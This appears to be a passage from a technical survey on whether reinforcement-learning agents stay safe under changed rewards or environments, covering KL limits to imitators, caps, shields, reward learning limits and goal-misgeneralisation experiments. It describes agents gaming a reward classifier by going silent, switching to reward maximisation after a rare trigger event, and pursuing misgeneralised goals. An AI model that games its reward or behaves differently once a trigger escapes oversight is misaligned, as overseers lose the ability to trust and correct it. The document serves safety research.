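Part of the problem is that small divergences don't add up the way distances do. Suppose a trusted person never takes a blue gem, and an imitator that has watched the person gives taking one a 1% chance. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes takes a blue gem and the person never does.

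Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the trusted policy and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The proof works as follows:

1. Pick a simple event that has never happened, such as the agent seeing a green door.
2. For each hypothesis about the trusted policy, there is another that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts near-perfect maximisation of the reward.
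3. The past can't tell the two hypotheses apart. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is still at least 2^−20 of the first one's, or about one in a million.
4. An agent that behaves normally until it sees a green door and then maximises the reward therefore has a total divergence from the imitator of at most 20 × ln 2, or 14 nats.

The 14 nats cover the rest of the agent's life, however long it is. More training data hardly helps either, because it only removes the events that have now happened from the set of those still to come. The researchers proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Moving an agent to a new layout is likely to produce such an event.

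The limit on counts relative to the imitator still holds, but the imitator's counts no longer reflect the trusted person's. The theorem also matters only if the budget is large enough to allow the switch. A 0.1-quantilizer of the same imitator could make a one-in-a-million switch at most ten times as likely.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely. This holds even if the base policy is the trusted policy, and the agent may take actions that the trusted policy never would.

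They tested the idea with the language model Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and an automatic classifier set the reward by scoring how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral was also the base policy. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With a budget of 10 nats, it used nearly all of it on the same strategy and succeeded only part of the time.

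A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubted that teachers in the training data were repeatedly silent even that often. They had GPT-3.5-turbo compare transcripts, and it chose the unmodified model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often and the 20-nat agents more often. A low average divergence per token therefore gives little assurance about how an agent will behave.

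The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out while incurring only a small KL penalty. It doesn't show that Mixtral resembles an ideal Bayesian imitator, or that reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple.

### Caps on an expected count

A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on some expected quantity to the usual problem of maximising return. For example, a designer can require that the agent collect at most one blue gem per episode on average. In the gem example with weights (1, 1), the best policy under this cap takes the mixed option a third of the time and the red option otherwise. It earns 4.67, which is 1.33 less than the best policy without the cap. The cap also holds under any other weights if the agent solves the constrained problem again for them.

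Solving the problem exactly by linear programming requires knowing the transition probabilities and the number of gems each action yields. If the real dynamics differ from the model, the simulation lemma limits how far the gem count can exceed the cap.

Without a model, an agent can learn to meet the cap by adjusting a penalty. *IR$^3$* (2026) uses this method to stop language models from exploiting flaws in their reward. The penalty rises when measured exploitation is above a cap and falls when it is below. The paper describes this as a guarantee that exploitation stays below the cap once training has converged. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, they list constrained policy optimisation among methods that encourage safety without ensuring it.

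In the gem example, a penalty of λ per blue gem lowers the blue weight from 1 to 1 − λ, so the best policy's blue count drops from 3 to 0 as λ passes 2/3, where the mixed and red options tie. As training adjusts λ up and down around 2/3, the agent may jump between 3 and 0, meeting the cap of 1 only on average over training. If training stops while the agent is collecting 3, the final policy will collect 3 in every episode. To avoid this, the designer has to measure the final policy's count or deploy a random mixture of policies from different stages of training.

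A cap also limits only what the designer measures. IR³ sets its cap on an estimate of how much the language model exploits its reward, so the cap doesn't limit exploitation that the estimate misses.

### Shields

A cap of one blue gem per episode on average still allows three blue gems in a third of all episodes. A designer who wants a rule to hold in every episode can use a shield, which monitors the agent and blocks any action that could break the rule. If the rule is never to take a blue gem, the shield removes the blue and mixed options. Under weights (1, 1), this lowers the best return from 6 to 4.

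A shield must block actions that make a later violation unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately. For example, if a corridor locks behind the agent and every way out runs over a blue gem, the shield has to stop the agent from entering. It therefore needs a list of the states that each action can lead to. A shield that keeps the chance of a violation below 1% also needs the probability of reaching each of those states. Neither shield needs information about the reward or how the agent chooses actions, so either can be used with a frozen network that nobody understands.

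Getting this knowledge is the main difficulty. In *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues decided against shields for a simulated robot because building them would have required full access to models that were too large. In a research agenda, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) wrote that existing methods for building safety into training need an accurate model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment, need fully known and differentiable dynamics, or don't scale to large domains.

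Shields can also undo other guarantees. Suppose a frozen policy always walks through a blue gem to reach four red ones. A shield would stop it at the blue gem, and if the policy keeps trying the same step, it collects no red gems instead of four. Delgrange and colleagues point out more generally that interfering with a trained policy may break guarantees already proved about it.

They propose to rely on partial knowledge instead. In their set-up, the designer knows a map of which rooms connect, but not how obstacles move inside each room. Their method has three steps:

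1. In a simulator, train a policy to leave each type of room in each direction without hitting anything.
2. Learn a simplified model of the room at the same time, with a bound on its error that holds with high probability.
3. Use the map and the simplified models to plan which policy to use in each room.

The researchers proved that the error bounds for the rooms give an error bound for the whole route. When the destination changes, the planner can reuse the room policies and their guarantees. This covers a change in reward as long as the new task is still to reach some room safely. They demonstrated the method in a grid and in the video game Doom, where the agent saw only images.

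### Aiming at a set number of objects

The most direct way to get predictable counts is to make a count the goal. An aspiration-based agent looks for a policy whose expected return, or expected count, equals a target or falls within a given range, instead of maximising return. For a target of two red gems, it could take the red option half the time and the empty option the other half. Changing the reward weights wouldn't affect this choice, because the agent doesn't use them.

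In a task with several steps, such an agent needs to know the lowest and highest expected counts it can still achieve after each action. It picks an action, or a random mixture of actions, whose ranges allow it to meet the target on average. It then sets a suitable target for the next state and repeats the procedure. Suppose the target is two blue gems and the agent enters a room where it can collect anything from 0 to 3. It takes all three with probability 2/3 and otherwise leaves with none.

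The guarantee applies to the average. An agent that instead maximises the chance of collecting exactly two gems might go to great lengths to become slightly more certain that it has two, whereas an agent that only has to match an average has no incentive to do this.

A target for one kind of object doesn't determine the counts of the others. In the gem example, if the agent averages two red gems, the blue count can be anything from 0 to 3.33. The designer can remove this ambiguity by setting both targets, for example at (2, 0), but the chosen point must be in the achievable set. The agent also needs an accurate model, and the simulation lemma bounds how far model errors can make it miss its target.

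An agent that aims at a target gives up any reward it could have earned beyond that target. With weights (1, 1), for example, an agent that aims at (2, 0) has a regret of 4.

### Asking for help

When the designer has neither a model nor an explicit base policy, the agent can ask a person for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) addresses a weakness in most learning theory, which assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. Learning algorithms typically try every kind of behaviour to find out what works. If taking a blue gem destroys the agent, an agent that learns this way will be destroyed before it can learn to avoid blue gems.

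One algorithm asks a mentor for help instead of trying dangerous actions. Its performance provably approaches the mentor's over time, while the rate at which it asks falls to zero. It needs the mentor's time, mostly early on. The guarantee only compares the algorithm with the mentor, so it doesn't rule out disasters that the mentor would cause.

Asking for help can also repair the problem with imitators. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pessimistic imitator, which keeps only the more plausible hypotheses about the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. In this example there are three such hypotheses:

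| Option | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mixed | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Empty | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If one of the three hypotheses is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does. An agent's divergence from the person is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. In particular, the agent never takes the mixed option if the person never would.

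The correct hypothesis stays on the list with high probability if the cut-off for plausibility is low enough. But a lower cut-off also keeps more wrong hypotheses, so the agent asks more often. An earlier theorem by Cohen and others shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the agent can't keep asking with a probability of 10% forever. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, even approximately. Staying close to human behaviour may also prevent an agent from doing much better than people.

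Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, proved a guarantee for an agent that can let an advisor choose any action for it. The agent knows that its environment is one of a finite list, and it observes the reward. The advisor has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that permanently lowers the best achievable long-run return, and that in every state it has at least some fixed chance of taking a nearly optimal action.

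Every so often, the agent picks one environment from the list at random, according to how likely each now seems, and plans as if it were the real one. Before each step, it checks whether the advisor might take the planned action in every environment still plausible. If it can't find a suitable action that passes, it lets the advisor act and learns from the choice. With high probability, the agent therefore takes only actions the advisor might take.

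Kosoy showed that the agent's regret, as a share of the largest possible return, is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor. Ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.1 when γ is 0.9999. Reducing it to 0.01 requires a planning horizon 10,000 times as long, so the guarantee is mainly about the limit as γ approaches 1.

Michael Cohen objected to a step in the proof that discards every state the agent can't reach from the start. He argued that this might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to cover only environments in which an agent can always get back from any state. But the agent may be able to reach a state from the start without being able to return from it. The proof allows such traps, and the first condition on the advisor is there to keep the agent out of them. Discarding unreachable states matters only if someone later moves the agent to a different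 starting point. The theorem would then need an advisor who is sane in the states reachable from there.

A more serious limitation, which Kosoy acknowledged, is that the advisor must already know how to avoid every catastrophe. An extension covers "corrupt" states, where neither the reward signal nor the advisor is reliable, but only if the advisor never enters one from a reliable state. The advisor's sanity also depends on the reward. An advisor who is expert at collecting red gems may never take a blue one. If only blue gems have value after the change, the agent can no longer count on that advisor for a nearly optimal action. The agent will still avoid what the advisor avoids, but the bound on its regret no longer applies.

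## Proofs that no guarantee is possible

A designer who can't write down the new reward might learn it from a person, by watching what the person does or asking which of two outcomes they prefer, and then train an agent on the learned reward. The earlier bounds would still hold if the learned reward were close enough to the true one, but several theorems show that common assumptions don't guarantee this. Another theorem shows that finding one policy for many similar environments can take an impossibly long time. These are all worst-case results. Each proof constructs a case that meets the assumptions but goes badly, which also suggests an extra assumption that would exclude that case.

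### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. Suppose the expert can pull a lever or walk away with nothing. In the training environment, the lever releases a red gem or a blue gem with equal probability. Reward A gives 3 for a red gem and −1 for a blue one, and reward B gives −1 for red and 3 for blue.

| Chance of a red gem | Value of the lever under A | Value of the lever under B |
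|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.6 | −0.6 |

When the lever releases red gems 50% of the time, experts with reward A and experts with reward B behave identically, so no number of demonstrations can tell the two rewards apart. If A is the true reward and an observer infers B, an agent trained on B does perfectly well in the training environment. But at a site where the lever releases red gems 90% of the time, the agent walks away and has a regret of 2.6.

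Even a tiny change in the lever can have this effect. A reward of −99 for red and 101 for blue also makes the lever worth 1 at 50%, but at 51% it is worth −1. With larger rewards of this kind, the lever at 51% could be worth any amount.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved this in general for rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action. For any true reward, and any choice of a number for each state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly and has those numbers as its average rewards in the new environment. The theorem covers all data that can be calculated from the expert's action values, including the behaviour of perfect experts and of experts who make a mistake less often the more reward it loses.

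In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how differently two rewards rank policies, using a distance from 0 to 1. This distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst regret from optimising one reward instead of the other. With unlimited data and a correct model of how the expert makes mistakes, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is 0 in the training environment. In a new environment, the distance between rewards that fit the data can be 1, even if the dynamics have changed in only one state, because the rewards can disagree about that state by enough to outweigh everything else.

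A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose the expert can take a direct route with a reward of 1, or a detour with a reward of 0 on its first step and 2 on its second. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 1.8. A second reward function gives −18 on the first step of the detour and 22 on the second, which is also worth −18 + 0.9 × 22 = 1.8. With γ = 0.8, the detour is worth 1.6 under the first reward function and −0.4 under the second, so an agent trained on the second takes the direct route and has a regret of 0.6 under the first. Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in the discount factor, the reward functions that fit the expert's behavior can again be as far apart as possible, unless actions never affect what happens next.

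Potential shaping turns the first reward into the second. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, Φ is −20 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere. The agent gets back on leaving a state what it lost on entering, but only if the discount factor is the γ used to calculate the added rewards.

### What preferences and restrictions add

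Preferences can reveal more about a reward than behaviour does. In the lever example, someone could ask the expert to compare a red gem with a blue one. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short stretches of behaviour and makes more mistakes when their returns are close. An observer who knows exactly how the error rate depends on the difference in return can use unlimited comparisons to work out the reward of every transition possible in the training environment. For example, if the person picks the red gem 88% of the time, a standard model of such mistakes implies that the red gem is worth 2 more than the blue one.

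If the person makes no mistakes, the comparisons reveal less. If the person always prefers red to blue and blue to nothing, the observer can't tell whether they would prefer a guaranteed blue gem to a coin toss between a red gem and nothing. Comparisons of whole episodes also leave potential shaping undetermined, so they don't protect against a change in the discount factor. If green gems appear only after the transfer, no comparison of events in training reveals their value.

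Another way to restore a guarantee is to restrict the possible rewards. If the observer knows that blue gems are worthless, and a lever with a 50% chance of giving a red gem is worth 1, then red gems must be worth 2, which determines the value of every other lever. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes earlier work that does this by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and that the environment has certain other properties. Under these assumptions, any reward that fits the data transfers as well as the true one.

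But the restriction has to be true. If the real reward is A and the observer wrongly assumes that blue gems are worthless, a lever that releases 10% red gems is worth 0.2 under the inferred reward. Its true value is −0.6, so the agent pulls the lever when it shouldn't.

### Experts in more than one environment

The observer can also watch the expert in a second environment. Suppose the same expert works at the site with 90% red gems, where the lever is worth 2.6. Writing r and b for the values of the gems, the observer now has two equations:

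0.5r + 0.5b = 1

0.9r + 0.1b = 2.6

The only solution is r = 3 and b = −1, which is reward A. The observer can then work out the value of any lever, including ones the expert has never seen.

The observer can learn the values 1 and 2.6 from behaviour only if the expert sometimes chooses the worse option. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert maximises the return plus a known bonus for randomness, such as an entropy bonus. At a temperature of 1, this expert pulls a lever worth 1 73% of the time and a lever worth 2.6 93% of the time. An expert without the bonus would pull both levers every time, so the observer would learn only that pulling each lever is better than not pulling it.

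They also assume that the expert visits every state reasonably often and that the reward depends on the state and action but not directly on the outcome. (The lever example fits if the agent receives its reward one step later, in the state where it holds the gem.) One expert then determines the reward up to potential shaping. Earlier work had shown that two experts determine the reward up to a constant if no shaping except a constant leaves both experts' policies unchanged, which a yes-or-no test on their environments can check. But this result needs the experts' exact policies, not just a finite number of demonstrations.

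With limited data, passing the test may not be enough. If the lever at the second site releases 51% red gems, the two equations still have a single solution, but the expert pulls the lever 73.9% of the time at the second site and 73.1% at the first. The observer would need about 26,000 demonstrations at each site for that gap to reach two standard errors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states where the test is passed, but the experts' actions barely affect which state comes next. As a result, the two experts are almost optimal for the exact opposite of the true reward. An agent trained on this opposite reward has a regret of about 4.8 in a third environment, where rewards can add up to at most 10.

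They therefore replaced the test with an angle. For each environment, the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour form a flat set, such as a line, and the true reward lies where the two sets cross. If they cross at a small angle, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. Suppose that both experts have a regret of at most ε under the learned reward. Then in every environment with the same states and actions, an agent optimised for the learned reward has a true regret of at most

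ε / (c × sin²(θ/2)),

where θ is the angle and c depends on the bonus and the training environments. (All regrets here include the bonus.) In the lever example, the lines cross at 39° if the second lever releases 90% red gems and at 1.1° if it releases 51%. The smaller angle makes 1/sin²(θ/2) about 1,100 times as large.

The constant c is often extremely small. With an entropy bonus at a temperature of 1, four actions, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the published bound multiplies ε by more than 10^18. With a bonus based on Tsallis entropy, this multiplier grows with the fifth power of the planning horizon instead of exponentially. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that their conditions are sufficient for the worst case and may not be necessary. In a small grid where the experts faced winds from different directions, the learned rewards transferred better as the angle increased.

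A second theorem covers a single expert and a small change in the dynamics. It assumes that the possible rewards are bounded, so it doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that any change could be disastrous. If every gem must be worth between −3 and 3, a reward of −99 is impossible. A lever worth 1 when 50% of its gems are red must then be worth between 0.96 and 1.04 at 51%. The range widens as the percentage moves further from 50%, and at 90% it is −0.6 to 2.6.

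If demonstrations are expensive, the observer has to choose where to watch the expert. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method with two phases:

1. Watch the expert in each available environment in turn until the estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. Then keep choosing the environment that would reveal most about whatever is still uncertain and matters for behaviour in the available environments.

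After n rounds, the largest regret across the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. In any other environment, an error can remain even with unlimited observation, because the available environments may all fail to reveal the relevant part of the reward. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

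Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows the expert's temperature. If the expert doesn't quite behave as assumed, the regret bound gains a term proportional to the expert's own regret. Skalse and Abate studied a common model of imperfect experts, in which the probability of an action depends exponentially on its value. They found that the learned reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the model is right about everything except possibly the temperature. People are unlikely to follow this model exactly, so the theorems may not apply to rewards inferred from human behaviour.

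### Small average errors

A designer might instead test a learned reward on a sample of situations and find that its average error is small. In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Fluri and colleagues proved that, for a given data distribution, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a learned reward to have that error and still lead to high regret.

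The gem example with weights (1, 1) shows why. Suppose the empty option makes up 1% of the data, and the learned reward is correct for the other three options but is 7 instead of 0 for the empty option. The average error is only 0.07. An agent that optimises this reward takes the empty option every time and has a regret of 6, the largest possible.

Let p be the share of the rarest option in the data. For the agent to choose an option with regret R, the learned reward must overrate that option and underrate the best one by at least R in total. This adds at least pR to the average error, so

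regret ≤ average error / p.

If the four options are equally common, an average error of 0.07 limits the regret to 0.28. No option has a regret between 0 and 2, so the agent must choose the best one. If the rarest option makes up 1% of the data, the limit is 7, which is too high to exclude any option.

A guarantee is therefore possible under the extra assumption that the data cover everything the agent could do, in large enough amounts for the error achieved. This is difficult in large environments. With a million state-action pairs, the rarest pair makes up at most a millionth of the data. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because it steers the agent towards states and actions whose learned reward is too high.

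### Paying for a means to an end

Some errors do great damage because the agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, which we can picture as searching for a key, holding the key and opening a chest. The true reward per step is 0 for searching, −1 for holding the key and a large number M for opening the chest.

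The agent has two actions, move and stay. If it moves while searching, it finds the key with a small probability ε and otherwise keeps searching. If it moves while holding the key, it opens the chest and then has to start searching again. It can also stay in the searching state or the key-holding state indefinitely.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent achieves by always moving. It then spends a share ε/(1 + 2ε) of its time holding the key and the same share opening the chest, so its average reward is

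ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

Now suppose that the reward used in training pays M/20 for holding the key instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. For M = 20 and ε = 1/50, the averages are as follows:

| Policy | True reward per step | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Keep searching without finding the key | 0 | 0 |
| Find the key and hold it forever | −1 | 1 |

The agent holds the key forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. It does this even though the chest still gives 20 times as much reward as the key, because it can open the chest only once every 52 steps on average.

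With a reward of M/20, the agent gets stuck only if ε is below 1/19. At ε = 1/15, always moving earns 1.24 per step under the mistaken reward, more than the 1 for holding the key, so the agent behaves as intended. The agent's behavior again jumps where two policies tie. Unlike the jumps in the count inequality example, this one can be disastrous, because the two policies tie only under the mistaken reward.

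Marklund and colleagues' main theorem concerns rewards that mix up means and ends. The value of a state includes the rewards the agent can expect later, so holding the key has a high value even though its immediate reward is negative. Suppose the training reward is a weighted average of the true reward and this value, with a weight of at least β on the value. The agent then holds the key forever if ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For β = 0.1, that is ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. For example, with β = 0.1, M = 20 and ε = 1/50, the mixed reward makes holding the key worth 0.93 more per step than searching, and a difference of 0.39 would be enough to trap the agent.

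They also show how a common method of learning from preferences can produce such a reward. The method assumes that people compare two short stretches of behaviour by the rewards received so far. But someone who sees the agent pick up a key may prefer that stretch because the key will open a chest later. If people compare single steps in this way, and there is unlimited data covering all the states, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. The agent then holds the key forever for almost any M above 1 when ε is 1/50.

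The result about what the method learns from preferences holds in any environment with finitely many states, but the proofs that the agent gets stuck cover only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily return to states with high value and poor reward. They cite an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. It stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key because it received reward for being there.

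A designer can still encourage the agent to find the key with potential shaping. For average rewards, this means giving a bonus when the agent picks up the key and taking it back when the agent moves on to the chest. The agent still loses 1 per step while holding the key, and the bonuses cancel over time, so every policy keeps its true average reward. The same property that prevents an observer from identifying a reward therefore lets a designer add hints without changing which policy is best. The designer must track these bonuses and deductions exactly, which a reward learned from preferences may not do.

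### Similar environments that are hard to learn from

Even with a correct reward, an agent may be unable to find a policy that works across environments. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, studied agents that train on environments drawn from some distribution and have to do well on average. They call the environments weakly proximate if three conditions hold:

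- They have the same states and actions.
- Their rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most small amounts in every state.
- One policy is close to optimal in all of them, measured from the starting state.

Suppose the agent takes H steps and the total reward is at most 1. If the rewards differ between environments by much less than 1/H per step, the simulation lemma guarantees that a policy trained in one environment will do nearly as well in the others. But Malik and colleagues proved that if the rewards differ by around 1/H per step, finding a policy within 0.25 of the best simple one can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with H or with the number of features describing the states. With two actions and 50 steps, there are 2^50 routes, or about 10^15, and in the worst case the agent has to try a large share of them.

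The result holds even if the transitions are identical and deterministic, the agent can test any action in any state without having to get there first, and an efficient algorithm can solve each environment on its own. A two-step example shows why solving each environment separately doesn't help. Suppose the agent chooses a corridor and then a door, and each corridor has two doors:

| Route | Gems at site 1 | Gems at site 2 |
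|---|---|---|
| Left corridor, left door | 1 | 1 |
| Left corridor, right door | 0 | 0 |
| Right corridor, left door | 1 | 0 |
| Right corridor, right door | 0 | 1 |

At both sites, the best possible return is 1 from either corridor, so the agent can't use these returns to choose between them. Only the left corridor contains a route that works at both sites, so a policy that takes the right corridor collects at most half a gem on average. With 50 choices in a row, the shared route can be hidden among all the others.

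Ye and colleagues' guarantee for the best single policy is consistent with this, because the number of environments it requires grows with the number of states, and a tree of 2^50 routes has at least 2^50 states. The minimax-regret theorem avoids the difficulty by assuming that training has already found a good policy.

Malik and colleagues remove the obstacle with a condition called strong proximity, which requires a single policy to be close to optimal in every environment from every state, including states that it would never reach itself. The two sites fail this condition because the best door in the right corridor differs between them. If the same door were best at both, either corridor would be a safe choice.

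Under strong proximity, the following algorithm works if the transitions are deterministic and the same in every environment:

1. In the current state, sample many environments and try each action in all of them.
2. For each result, estimate the best return still possible in that environment.
3. Average these estimates over the environments, and choose the action with the highest average.
4. Repeat from the next state.

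This works because a single policy can come close to the best return in all the environments, so the agent can achieve the averages it compares. If the shared policy is within α of optimal from every state and the estimates of the best return are accurate to within β, then with high probability the result is within ε + 3αH + 3βH of the best average return. The designer can reduce ε by sampling more environments. The rewards can differ by any amount between environments, as long as the shared policy remains close to optimal.

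The amount of data no longer grows exponentially, but it can still be large. For 50 steps, two actions and ε = 0.1, a guarantee that holds with 95% probability requires about 2.1 million sampled environments for each step. The shared policy also has to be very good, because an α of 0.001 adds 0.15 to the possible loss, and an α of 0.01 adds 1.5, which is more than the largest possible return.

Malik and colleagues say their positive result is far from reinforcement learning practice, mainly because it requires deterministic environments with the same states. They suggest that the exact condition for efficient learning lies between weak and strong proximity. A designer who changes only the reward can easily meet the requirement of identical transitions, but strong proximity is much harder to meet because it fails whenever the new reward requires clearly different behaviour in even one state.

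## Experiments in small environments

The proofs so far assume that an agent is close to optimal, or that it pursues some goal that fits its training. Researchers have tested these assumptions in small games by training an agent, changing what the game contains and watching what the agent collects.

### More keys than chests

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze game that Barnett had suggested in 2019. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening a chest earns reward. Barnett proposed training the agent where chests are plentiful and keys scarce, then testing it where keys are plentiful. He predicted that it would learn to collect keys for their own sake.

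Koch and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. During testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

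Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, and others with 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent with time to reach everything can open at most 3 chests in either kind of level. When there are only 3 keys, each one lets the agent open another chest, so an agent that hunts for keys and opens whatever chests it passes will reach the maximum. When there are 10 keys, any beyond the third are useless. But the agent never had a surplus key in training, so training never discouraged it from fetching one. Koch and colleagues add that picking up keys happens more often than opening chests, which may make it easier to learn.

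The agent could have earned about as much reward in training by repeatedly fetching one key and opening the nearest chest, a rule that keeps working when keys are plentiful. The training reward therefore doesn't explain why the agent learned the rule it did instead of this one. The reward was also correct throughout, unlike in the earlier example, where the agent holds a key forever because it is rewarded for doing so.

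Training on levels with surplus keys would help, but the pressure to ignore them would be weak. Koch and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour to a useless key reduces the return still to come by only 4.9%, provided the episode doesn't end first.

### Running past the coin

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left and has to avoid obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, the only source of reward. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. A later version of their paper calls this goal misgeneralisation.

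They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Agents ran past the coin less often as this share rose, and 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third. The bound for frozen policies is weak at 2% because it divides the training regret by 0.02, so an agent that misses 1% of the coins in training could still miss half of those in random places.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. It had never seen a coin in the other 80%, so no bound based on its training return covers this success. An agent can generalise well without meeting the conditions of any theorem, but nobody could have predicted from the theorems that this one would.

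*CoinRun* (2023) describes a way to correct an agent's goal after the coin has moved. A standard agent did only 3.63% better than the baseline, and even this margin may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. A second agent learned to go for the coin. It kept learning in the changed levels, but without any information about the reward there.

Koch and colleagues found that the standard agent's actor and critic had learned different things, so "reaching the end of the level" does not quite describe its goal. The actor, which chooses actions, had learned to move right. The critic, which estimates the return still to come and is used in training the actor, had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Its estimates were highest there, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, it kept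 going right and passed through all 114 times it got there. A designer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted that it would stay at the wall.

In some agents, the goal also depends on the layout. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network of the kind Turner described. In 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Features of the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. A theorem that attributes one fixed goal to such an agent would be wrong about its behavior in many mazes.

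### One score for each object

Each of these experiments covers one training method and one or two changes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) instead varied the training history systematically and measured what each agent preferred afterwards.

The 298 agents moved through random 8-by-8 mazes, which they saw as images. Each maze contained a goal object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, giving 12 possible goals. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, every other step gave a reward of −0.1, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

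For the test, Brown and Young added one new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent 100 times with each pair, about 8.2 million episodes in all, and recorded which object it reached first, if any. Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

To check this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. Under their model, the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

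P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs that were not near-ties. A frozen agent's choices can therefore look much like those of a noisy agent with fixed reward weights, although nobody set those weights as a reward.

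The scores also showed what the agents had learned from their goals:

- **Shape mattered more than colour.** An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects. Crosses had the strongest pull of all. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.
- **Earlier goals persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds.
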